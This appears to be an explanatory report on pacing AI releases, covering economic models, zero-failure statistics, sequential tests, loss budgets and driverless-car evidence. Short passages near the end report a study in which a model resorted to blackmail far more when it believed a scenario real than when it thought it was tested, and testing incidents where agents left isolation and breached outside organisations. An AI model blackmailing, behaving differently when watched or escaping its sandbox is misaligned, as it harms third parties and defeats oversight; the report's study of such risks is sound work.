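| Probability of a flaw | Withdrawal | Learning by waiting | Learning by deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | free | release to all (1.028) | release to all (1.028) |
| 8% | impossible | wait (0.828) | release to 65% (0.457) |
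| 11% | free | wait (0.801) | release to all (0.701) |
| 11% | impossible | wait (0.801) | release to 44% (0.086) |
| 15% | free | wait (0.765) | release to all (0.265) |
| 15% | impossible | wait (0.765) | never release (0) |

Without any learning, the developer would release to everyone at 8 percent and to nobody at 11 or 15. So Gans's assumption does not always favour faster release. When release is irreversible, it makes an optimistic developer more cautious and a somewhat pessimistic one willing to release to some people. The table also doesn't justify releasing widely to learn something the developer could have found out by waiting. At 11 percent with free withdrawal, doing so would leave the developer 0.1 worse off, and at 15 percent it would leave it 0.5 worse off.

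Efforts to limit harm also affect the value of learning by deploying. Gans mentions stronger cybersecurity, education and social security, and an archive of documents with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people could later recognise faked history. Such measures reduce d, which lowers the expected harm from a trial but also reduces what the developer gains from discovering a flaw. With a flaw probability of 15 percent and free withdrawal, the most an alarm can save in the second period is 0.9 × 0.15 × 9 = 1.215. If protection halved d to 5, this would fall to 0.54, and full release would be worthwhile even without learning.

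Evidence that an AI system is harmful is also more useful if people have an alternative. Gans recommends funding several AI architectures at once, so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons committed the industry to designs that were not the best for safety or efficiency.

### Why the first users may teach the most

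Gans's assumption that the alarm is proportional to scale makes small trials look worse than they often are. The thousandth user to try an obvious request reveals little that the first did not. Suppose that a flawed system released to everyone would cause 20 noticeable failures per period on average, each independent of the others. At scale x the average is 20x, and the chance of at least one failure, and so of an alarm, is

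1 − exp(−20x).

A release to 5 percent of users now reveals a flaw 63 percent of the time, and a release to 10 percent reveals it 86 percent of the time. Most of the information comes from the early users, but the harm still grows in proportion to the number of people who have the system.

At a flaw probability of 15 percent with free withdrawal, the developer's total is

−0.5x + 0.9 × [−0.5 + 1.35 × (1 − exp(−20x))],

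as long as the part in square brackets is positive. The best scale is about 19 percent of users. There the trial has an expected loss of 0.10, the alarm detects a flaw 98 percent of the time, and the total is 0.64. Full release is worth 0.27, because the other 81 percent of users add to the expected harm and almost nothing to the information. Even a trial with 5 percent of users is worth slightly more than full release, at 0.29.

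So a small first stage can be right even when reversal is free. It also makes much riskier systems worth trying. With this alarm, a trial is worthwhile up to a flaw probability of about 37 percent, compared with 17.4 percent when the alarm was proportional to scale. The argument for starting small applies only above the 10 percent break-even level. At 8 percent, each additional user is worth having regardless of what the developer learns, so a developer that can withdraw freely should still release to everyone.

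When the developer cannot withdraw the system, both reasons apply. At 8 percent, the best first stage shrinks from 65 percent of users to about 16 percent, and its value rises from 0.457 to 0.73, not far below the 0.828 available when the developer learns the truth without any release. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments where harm might be hard to reverse, so that people can identify the harm while they can still limit it. He also wants institutions and infrastructure that make AI adoption easier to reverse.

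This analysis assumes that the developer will notice a failure and recognise its cause, and that it knows the average number of noticeable failures to be 20. A developer that expects 20 when the true average is 2 will run its trial with 19 percent of users and detect a flaw only about a third of the time. Statistical testing is then needed to determine how much a stage with no observed failures proves.

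### Taxes, trials and different beliefs

The analysis so far assumes that one decision-maker bears all the benefits and all the harm. A company that releases an AI system usually bears only part of the harm, so it has reason to release too widely. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that each firm counts only the square root of the damage, so a firm whose sector would suffer damage of 4 acts as if it were 2. With the slower-growing technology, 92 percent of sectors would be using it by year 30, when only 29 percent should be. Firms can also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use it.

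Economists' usual answer is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, setting a separate tax for each sector fully solves the problem, provided the regulator knows the damage in each. A single tax rate for all sectors can slow adoption but cannot change the order in which they adopt. They therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, which in their paper means that low-damage sectors may adopt freely while the others must wait until a set date. This is always better than leaving firms alone if the regulator chooses the limits well.

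In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that taxes also fail because developers and regulators disagree about the danger. Suppose a regulator puts the probability of a flaw at 15 percent and the developer sincerely puts it at 5. The developer receives the whole benefit of 1 per period, and the law makes it pay for all harm after the event. It expects to pay 0.5 and keep a profit of 0.5, so it releases to everyone. The regulator expects harm of 1.5 from the same release, a net loss of 0.5. If they agreed on the probability, the tax would lead the developer to do exactly what the regulator wanted. Because the developer is more optimistic, it expects to pay less than the harm the regulator expects, and the tax doesn't deter it.

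The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate of 15 percent. This stops the full release, but the developer will still choose the wrong size of trial. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with a share x of users produces useful information with probability (x/κ)^a, where κ is the share that would make the information certain and a is less than 1. Here too the early users teach most. Unlike in Gans's model, a trial that yields no information leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. The best size depends on the ratio

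Λ = expected future gain from the information / expected loss now per unit of scale.

For the regulator in the running example, Λ is 0.9 × 0.85 / 0.5, or 1.53. If a is one half, the best trial covers a share Λ²/(4κ) of users, capped at κ, the share needed to make the information certain. When that requires a full release, κ is 1 and the trial should cover 59 percent of users. When a tenth of users is enough, the trial should cover only that tenth, and its value is 0.715, compared with 0.29 when κ is 1.

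The optimistic developer thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the system will prove sound, so its Λ is 1.71. With κ equal to 1, it will run the trial with 73 percent of users instead of 59 percent, even after paying the regulator's tax. An additional tax could correct this, but the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes. It cannot simply ask, because the developer can lower its tax by claiming to be more pessimistic than it is. A single tax rate for all developers makes trials the right size only on average.

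Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-step policy. The regulator first either permits full release or limits the developer to a trial of a stated size. It then uses the trial's results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and will expand its trial as far as the limit allows. The policy also works when limited liability protects developers from paying for damage greater than their revenue. Taxes on actual harm fail in that case, even when everyone agrees about the risk.

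A maximum size can stop a developer from testing too widely but cannot make a reluctant one test more. The preprint shows that a tax could produce the same result if it took all revenue from any developer that departed from the best plan, so the conclusion applies to ordinary taxes at a fixed rate per user.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of 5 percent is correct instead, full release would be worth 1.355, while the trial with 59 percent of users followed by the regulator's decision would be worth about 0.95. No one can tell from the disagreement alone which side is mistaken. The policy is best when society has more reason to trust the regulator than the developer, or when developers ignore much of the harm to others.

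They model irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Under that assumption, the regulator should allow any system whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and forbid the rest, because the results of a trial could only improve decisions in the second period. But a developer that cannot recall a system from existing users can still decide whether to give it to new ones, which is why the running example favoured releasing to 65 percent of users at first.

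Regulators already use limited trials in other industries. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have followed. The group also reports that the United States and Germany test self-driving vehicles under similar programmes. When the researchers first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that an AI company would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

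### Which harms fit which kind of learning

Laboratory work and time are most likely to reveal dangers that lie in the system itself. Experts can try to make a model write an attack on a computer network before the model is released, and they will probably get better at this with practice. Gans thinks lab learning works when the process under study behaves the same way outside the lab, as with medicines, building materials and many physical products. Delaying release can be worthwhile for dangers in the system itself if researchers use the time to test for them. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits these dangers fairly well, although their list of possible disasters also includes mass unemployment, which no laboratory could reproduce.

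A small trial is likely to reveal more about accidents and unforeseen uses than about deliberate misuse, since a developer usually chooses first users it trusts. The absence of fraud in a trial among hospitals and universities does not show that the general public would use the system honestly.

Other harms appear only when a large part of society has changed its behaviour. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A company that gives an AI assistant to a hundred accountants can measure how much faster they work, but not what happens to accountants' wages when every firm has one. A short trial could also give misleading results and stop something beneficial. Gans suggests that AI might at first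 discourage students by making assessment harder, and later help them through personal tuition.

For harms of this kind, the early stages of a release may reveal the least. Suppose the chance of an alarm is x³, where x is the share of users who have the system. A release to a fifth of users then reveals a flaw less than 1 percent of the time, and a release to half reveals it 12.5 percent of the time. If the developer cannot withdraw the system and the probability of a flaw is 8 percent, the best first stage covers about 86 percent of users and is worth 0.41, hardly more than the 0.38 from releasing to everyone at once. Staged deployment then offers little protection, and measures that reduce the harm itself are likely to be more useful. Releasing faster would reveal the problem sooner, as Gans argues, but only after most people were exposed to it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how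 much of the change society could still undo.

Some harms appear only after people have used a system for a long time. Guerreiro and colleagues cite experimental evidence that relying on language models may weaken people's memory and make them less engaged with their work, effects that users tend to overlook because the immediate results are good. To detect an effect that takes five years to appear, a developer has to keep some people on the system for years and compare them with others who do not use it. Recruiting ten times as many users would not reveal the effect in six months. Economists have combined learning by waiting and learning by deploying in a model that implies a limit on how fast to release a system, but for slow harms the most informative stage may be a long one with no change in access.

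## What a stage without failures shows, and how fast to widen access

The trials in the previous section depended on a flawed system causing an average of 20 noticeable failures at full release, a number the developer would not really know. The developer sees only how much people have used the system and how many failures have been noticed, and in an early stage there are often none. From this it must judge how often the system might still fail and how many more people to admit.

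### The rule of three

Suppose that each use fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still fairly compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 uses without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 3,000 uses without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. The rule works well for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has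 done 100 operations without a death cannot rule out that the operation kills almost 3 patients in 100.

The rule also means that a clean stage is strong evidence against any flaw that would have caused an average of three or more failures during that stage. In the running example, a flawed system released to 15 percent of users would cause an average of three noticeable failures per period. One clean period at that size therefore reduces the probability of a flaw from 8 percent to about 0.4 percent.

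3/n is an upper limit, and developers who use it as an estimate can overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism builds up when several such limits are combined. If a developer watches for five kinds of failure and sees none in 3,000 uses, adding the five limits gives 5 in 1,000. But the developer has seen no failure of any kind in those 3,000 uses, so the limit for all five together is still 1 in 1,000.

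*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire when a decision depends on it. Suppose an old system is known to fail once in 200 uses and its replacement has had 300 clean uses. The upper limit for the replacement is 1 in 100, so a developer that compares the two figures keeps the old system. But if every failure rate was equally likely before those 300 uses, the best estimate for the replacement is about 1 in 300, and keeping the old system probably means more failures.

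### What a clean record predicts about the next stage

A developer at a gate also wants to know whether the next, larger stage will be clean. Assume again that before any use, every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n clean uses, the probability density of the failure rate is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next m uses are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^m over this distribution, which is

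(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

The expected number of failures in those m uses is m/(n + 2). For a system with 1,000 clean uses behind it, the two formulas give:

| Total uses after the next stage | Chance of no failure in it | Expected failures in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99 |

A tenfold rise in total exposure therefore has only about a 10 percent chance of passing without a failure, whether the rise is from 1,000 uses to 10,000 or from a million to ten million. Dividing the rise into smaller stages doesn't change that chance, but it reduces the number of failures to expect before the developer can respond. If the developer goes from 1,000 uses to 10,000 in a single stage and examines the results only at the end, it should expect nine failures. If it doubles total use at each gate, it should expect about one failure in the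 next stage before it can stop.

The uniform prior is very pessimistic, though, because it gives a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only a 0.1 percent chance before testing. In the running example, the system has a 92 percent chance of being sound. If a sound system never fails and a flawed one is equally likely to have any failure rate, then after 1,000 clean uses the chance of a failure in the next 9,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. If a flawed system instead fails on average once in 10,000 uses, the chance is about 4 percent. After the same clean record, the chance of a failure could therefore be 90 percent, 4 percent or almost zero, depending on what the developer believed before testing.

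Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a method for this problem, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only those prior beliefs that it can defend with evidence, and then calculates with the least favourable distribution that agrees with them. Suppose that a developer can defend a 92 percent probability that its system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and wants to claim a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the good systems all fail exactly once in 10,000 uses and the other 8 percent fail just over once in 1,000, since these are the bad systems most likely to get through a trial unnoticed. After 3,000 clean uses, the confidence in the claim is at least

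0.92 × 0.9999^3000 / (0.92 × 0.9999^3000 + 0.08 × 0.999^3000),

or about 99.4 percent. The calculation is only as good as the evidence for the 92 percent, which has to come from something other than the clean record, such as the way engineers built the system or the history of similar ones.

### Wald's sequential test

The rule of three doesn't apply once a failure has occurred, and it doesn't indicate when to stop collecting evidence. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) addresses both problems with a procedure developed for quality control in factories. The developer chooses one failure rate it would accept and one it would not, and after every use compares how likely the record so far would be under each.

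Take 1 in 10,000 as acceptable and 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable. The developer also chooses how often it is willing to be wrong, here 5 percent in each direction. It then keeps a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, divided by its probability if the rate is 1 in 10,000. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start the ratio at 1.
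2. After each clean use, multiply it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.001/0.0001, or 10.
4. If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, stop the release.
5. If it falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, widen access.
6. Otherwise, continue at the present scale.

With no failures, the ratio falls to 1/19 after ln(19)/0.0009005, or about 3,270, clean uses. One failure adds ln(10)/0.0009005, or about 2,560, to the number required. Two early failures raise the ratio to nearly 100 and stop the release. Because clean uses lower the ratio, a second failure stops the release only if it comes within about the first 1,840 uses. A third stops it if it comes within about the first 4,400.

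Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when the true failure rate is one of the two chosen rates. With a number of uses fixed in advance, the developer would need about 6,300 uses to reach similar error rates, and would stop the release if it saw three or more failures. Wald's test takes about 4,200 uses on average if the system is acceptable and about 2,400 if it is not. It therefore saves the most uses when the system is unacceptable, which is when each further use does the most harm. If the true failure rate is between the two chosen rates, say 1 in 2,500, the test can take longer and may either accept or reject the system.

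If both failure rates are ten times lower, the developer needs ten times as many uses without a failure to tell them apart. Distinguishing 1 in a million from 1 in 100,000 takes about 327,000 such uses. A popular chatbot may reach that number in an hour, but a system that plans surgical operations might take years.

The 5 percent error rates often used in Wald's test are a convention, and they ignore both the prior probability of a flaw and the cost of each mistake. Suppose that a flawed system in the running example fails once in 1,000 uses and a sound one once in 10,000. A single failure near the start raises the probability of a flaw from 8 percent to about 47 percent. Release stops being worthwhile when that probability reaches 10 percent, so the developer should stop, but under Wald's test with 5 percent error rates it would continue at the same scale. Before using the test, the developer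 should work out the probability of a flaw at which it would rather stop, and set the test's upper limit to match.

### Why repeated looks need correction

Developers watch their systems every day, but an ordinary statistical test isn't designed for repeated checks. A test's 5 percent false-alarm rate applies if the developer runs it once. If the developer runs it at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent, because each check can produce one.

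The same mistake is more dangerous when a developer is looking for reassurance. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and the developer requires 3,000 clean uses before widening access. The system has a 5 percent chance of passing. But if the developer attempts a repair and restarts the count after each failure, and no repair fixes the cause, the chance of passing is 40 percent within ten attempts and 64 percent within twenty. The record of the successful attempt would look the same as a safe system's. The developer should keep the earlier failures in the calculation unless it has separate evidence that a repair worked.

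Wald's limits allow continuous monitoring. If the true rate is the acceptable one, the likelihood ratio's expected value after the next use always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. For the same reason, the ratio, which starts at 1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can check it after every use without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1 in 20.

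### Widening access within a loss budget

Wald's test determines when to leave a stage but not how large the next one should be. Many companies use a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for instance, lets developers release an update in stages over seven days. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that calculates the size of each stage from the results so far.

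At each stage, a company gives the new version to some randomly chosen users and leaves the others on the old one. The loss from a stage is how much worse, in total, the users with the new version do than they would have done with the old one. The company can't observe this loss directly because each user has only one version at a time, so the algorithm estimates it by comparing the two groups. Before the release begins, the company sets a budget for the total loss over all stages and the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it.

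The stages share both the budget and this probability. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the risks allowed in the separate stages, and ε is the risk allowed for the whole release, they must satisfy

(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the company divides a total risk of 5 percent equally among ten stages, each stage gets about 0.5 percent. The company can also hold back part of the risk budget for later stages, which is useful if engineers expect to improve the new version along the way.

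Before each stage, the algorithm combines a prior with all the results so far to get a posterior distribution for the average outcome under each version. From this it calculates a distribution for the total loss if m users receive the new version next. It then chooses the largest m, up to half of the users, for which the chance of exceeding the budget is within the stage's allowance. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, finding m only requires solving a quadratic equation. If no m meets the condition, nobody gets the new version.

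Under the settings that Li and colleagues use in their simulations, each stage has 500 users, the budget is a loss of 500 units, outcomes have a variance of 10 across users, and the prior is almost uninformative. At first the new version could be very bad, so only 13 users receive it. If those 13 do one unit better on average than the users with the old version, the next stage covers 250 users, the maximum. If there is no difference, it covers 206. If they do one unit worse, it still covers about 140, because the average for 13 people is unreliable and most of the budget is unspent. The algorithm is designed to widen access as fast as the budget allows. A company that wanted evidence of benefit before each widening would have to add that condition.

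In four sets of 5,000 simulated releases, each with a different distribution of outcomes, the loss exceeded the budget about 1.2 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent allowed. The paper's text describes the new version as one unit better than the old, but a loss of 500 would then be almost impossible. Two of the printed settings make the new version one unit worse, and the 1.2 percent probably refers to that case. The method then widens access somewhat more slowly than the permitted risk requires.

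Li and colleagues also compare their algorithm with a bandit method, named after slot machines, which gradually moves users to whichever option appears better. If q is the current probability that the new version is better, the method gives it to a share

q^c / [q^c + (1 − q)^c]

of users, where c is a constant that the company must choose. With a small c the release began too aggressively, and with a large c it continued too slowly, and the method didn't keep to the budget. This is an informative result for companies that use such methods, but hardly a surprising one, since the bandit method contains no budget.

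A further test used averages from a six-stage release at LinkedIn and simulated the individual users. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule without a stated budget, but it roughly matched what the algorithm would have recommended for a budget of 1,500 units with much of it held back until later. Li and colleagues suggest that a company's release schedule could be used to work out afterward how much loss it was implicitly prepared to accept. An outside auditor could try this with an AI developer's schedule if the developer disclosed what it had measured at each stage.

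In the running example, a flawed system released at scale x causes a net loss of 9x per period. Suppose the developer sets a loss budget of 0.9 and accepts a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. The probability of a flaw is 8 percent, which is above that limit, so the first stage must be small enough that even a flawed system stays within the budget. That means releasing to at most a tenth of users. At that scale, a flawed system causes two noticeable failures on average and has a 13.5 percent chance of causing none. If the first stage produces no noticeable failures, the probability of a flaw falls to about 1.2 percent, which is low enough for the developer to release to everyone. The chance that the system is flawed and gets through the first stage unnoticed is 0.08 × 0.135, or about 1.1 percent, so the whole plan stays within the 5 percent limit.

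### When the next stage differs from the last

All these methods use the last stage to predict the next. Li and colleagues' guarantee explicitly requires that the effect of the new version stay roughly constant or improve. In a fifth set of simulations, the new version became one unit worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to control the risk because it kept setting the scale of the release from earlier, better results. The effects of a public AI release can also worsen from stage to stage, for several reasons.

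New users may use the system differently from the first ones. Suppose the first stage produces 10,000 uses without a failure, but only 200 of them are of a type that will be common among later users. The limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 for the first stage as a whole, but 3 in 200, or 1.5 percent, for that type. If that type makes up half of all use after the gate, the limit for the whole system rises to about 0.8 percent, roughly 25 times what the developer calculated. Recruiting more of the same early users would do little to lower this limit. The developer could instead choose first users who resemble the later ones, or record uses by type and apply the rule of three to each type.

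In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that the record of failures needs similar detail. They study a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. A simple log may count braking for no reason and failing to brake before a collision as the same kind of error. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious assumptions about the missing details can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI developer has the same problem if its log does not distinguish refusing a harmless request from helping with a harmful one.

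Developers learn of some failures late. Suppose a stage lasts 30 days, with use spread evenly over it, and people take 30 days on average to notice and report a failure, with exponentially distributed delays. By the end of the stage, the developer has heard of only 37 percent of the failures, so the rule of three gives a limit of about 8/n instead of 3/n. Waiting another month before the gate would remove most of this error.

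Wider access also gives attackers more reason to look for weaknesses, so the failure rate per use can rise. A criminal gains little from finding a weakness in a system with a thousand users, but much more once banks and hospitals depend on it. Once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it, so failures are no longer independent. Developers therefore have to rely more on people who are paid to attack the system before it reaches the public.

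Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, so an outside event that makes one copy fail, such as a faulty update to software they all use, affects them all. Having more users adds no evidence about how likely such an event is. After twelve months without one, the upper limit on its monthly probability is about 22 percent, whether the system had a hundred users or a hundred million. For example, during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets where the traffic lights had failed, and the company suspended its service there. Millions of ordinary trips had not tested the fleet's response to a power cut on that scale.

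Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being evaluated.

Finally, the system changes between stages. A repaired or retrained hosted model is, strictly speaking, a new system, and an assessor who took this literally would discard all earlier evidence after every update. Salako and Muhammad cite work by other researchers that lets assessors carry earlier evidence over to the new version if they can justify believing that the change was an improvement. That belief is often reasonable for a small repair to ordinary software, but it is harder to justify for a retrained language model, because training that corrects one behaviour can alter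 others.

### Driverless cars as the best-measured case

Driverless cars are the AI systems for which these calculations have been tested most thoroughly, because the unit of exposure is obvious and police already record crashes by human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a lower rate with 95 percent confidence takes

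3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

*Certified Control* (2021) compared this figure with the 20 million miles that Waymo then claimed to have driven. Even with no deaths, 20 million miles would leave an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), but a simulated mile counts fully only if the simulation includes the situations in which real cars crash.

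For some systems, operation without failure can never supply enough evidence of reliability by itself. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the required reliability is often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, a typical order of magnitude for aircraft controls, one computer would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. A million copies of an AI system could accumulate the same number of hours in four months, but this would expose a million users to a system that nobody had yet shown to be safe. The combined hours would also provide the same evidence only if the copies failed independently.

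Waymo has since driven far enough to answer part of RAND's question. Its published safety data covered 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Waymo reported about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence for those cities and conditions, although Waymo produced the comparison itself and the result depends partly on how one calculates the human rate. The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. Even if no deaths had occurred in 127 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that RAND used.

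The difference comes from how common the events are. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in 5 million miles, a fleet needs only 15 million miles without one to show that it does better. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also monitoring near misses. Where these are much more common than losses, a developer that investigates and corrects their causes can gain confidence faster than losses occur. If there are 100 near misses for every crash, 3 million miles without a near miss support the same upper limit on the crash rate as 300 million miles without a crash. But this requires the ratio to hold for the new system, and a car with unusual weaknesses might crash without many near misses first.

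Interventions make near misses hard to count. If a safety driver or a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and note that the result depends on the model the engineers use. AI developers face the same problem whenever a filter blocks a model's answer or an employee halts an agent. Most of the harm they want to count is also less clearly defined than a collision.

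Salako and Muhammad cite a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for pacing a release, called confidence bootstrapping. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how likely a fleet is to get through a limited period ahead without a failure. An operator that cannot yet show that its cars are safe for a lifetime of driving may be able to show that a small fleet will very probably have no fatal crash in the next month. If the month passes safely, the evidence supports a larger fleet or a longer period. This limits the risk while little is known, and it replaces RAND's demand for 275 million miles in advance with a series of smaller claims. Waymo expanded in roughly this order, starting with few cars in one area and adding others as its record grew. Each new city still has roads, weather and habits that the earlier record only partly covers.

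### Exposure before the first stage

The calculations in this section start when the first outside user receives access, but AI agents, which can operate computers and use the internet on their own, can cause harm before then. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined the attack.

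Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The incidents went back to April. In September, Reuters reported a fourth. Both companies paused some of their training or testing over the summer.

These tests had no users, but exposure had already begun if it is measured in hours during which an agent could affect someone else's computers. The organisations affected had not agreed to take part in a trial. A developer that calculates a loss budget from the day of release would leave out these losses and miss some of its best evidence, since the tests revealed behaviour that a small release to cautious customers might not have produced for months.

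For systems of this kind, the first gate has to come before the first test in which an agent might reach the outside world. The developer has little track record to rely on at that point, so the size of the first stage depends mainly on how many agents run at once, what they can reach and how quickly someone can stop them. By the rule of three, if no agent leaves its isolated environment in 100 tests, the escape rate could still be as high as 3 percent. A laboratory that runs thousands of such tests a year should expect some escapes unless it has better reasons than a clean record to trust the isolation.

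## Exit options and what they are worth

A flaw may appear after the developer widens access, even if none appeared in the previous stage. How much that matters depends on whether the developer can withdraw the system and at what cost. The running example has so far covered only free withdrawal and no withdrawal, but most real systems fall between the two.

Suppose that the developer releases the system to everyone in the first period and so learns whether it is flawed. If the system is sound, it stays in use. If it is flawed, another period of use yields b − d, or −9, while withdrawal costs k. Withdrawal therefore saves d − b − k, provided this is positive. The saving comes one period later and only if there is a flaw, so in advance the exit option is worth

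δμ(d − b − k).

With a flaw probability of 8 percent, the exit option is worth 0.072 × (9 − k). If k is 0, that is 0.648, the same as the loss avoided by waiting in the earlier case, because both let the developer avoid the second period of harm. If k is 9 or more, the option is worth nothing, because exiting is no better than leaving a flawed system running.

Full release is then worth 1.028 − 0.072k. Waiting is worth 0.828 if the developer will learn the truth without any release, so releasing now is better only if k is below about 2.8. Releasing early gains the developer 0.2 in the first period but carries an 8 percent chance of losing k in the second.

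The same comparison gives the highest flaw probability at which full release is right. This threshold is b/(d + δk) if it will become clear whether the system is flawed even without a full release, and (1 + δ)b/(d + δb + δk) if only a full release can reveal this.

| Reversal cost k | Value of the exit at 8% | Value of full release at 8% | Limit if the truth arrives anyway | Limit if only full release reveals it |
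|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.648 | 1.028 | 10.0% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.884 | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.288 | 0.668 | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0.380 | 5.5% | 10.0% |

A developer that can withdraw a system with little loss can therefore justify riskier releases. At a flaw probability of 15 percent, full release has an expected loss of 0.95 over the two periods if the developer cannot withdraw, compared with the expected gain of 0.265 calculated earlier for withdrawal without loss. But a developer that overestimates how easily it can withdraw will make releases it should not. If it thinks it would lose nothing by withdrawing but would actually lose 5, it will expect a gain of 0.265 when the release has an expected loss of 0.41. The release stops being worthwhile once the loss from withdrawing, k, reaches about 2.

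The reversal cost also affects the size of the first stage. In the earlier case, a flawed system causes an average of 20 noticeable failures at full release. Suppose k is proportional to the number of users. Once the stage is large enough to reveal almost any flaw, each added unit of scale brings 0.2 in the first period and adds 0.072k to the expected cost of withdrawal. At 8 percent, the developer should release to everyone if k is below 2.8 and start smaller if k is higher. With k at 5, the best first stage covers about 21 percent of users and is worth 0.79, compared with 0.67 for full release.

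### Why stopping takes more evidence than not starting

Suppose that k is 2, one period remains and the developer will learn nothing more. The expected payoff from running the system for that period is 1 − 10μ, where μ is the probability of a flaw, so the developer should not start a release if μ is above 10 percent. If the system is already in use, withdrawing it means a loss of 2, so the developer should withdraw it only if μ is above 30 percent. At 20 percent, the developer should not start a release but should continue one already under way, because the expected loss of 1 from another period is smaller than the loss of 2 from withdrawing.

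A company's decision to keep a system in use is therefore no evidence that it would release the same system today. A regulator may likewise be right to refuse approval for a new system while tolerating an equally risky one that people already use.

The gap is smaller for a system that will be used for a long time, because the developer incurs k once while a flaw does harm in every period. The stopping limit falls from 30 percent to about 20.5 percent if two periods remain, and to 12 percent if people could use the system indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 2 now is equivalent to a loss of 0.2 in every period from now on, so the developer should not accept an expected loss of more than 0.2 per period.

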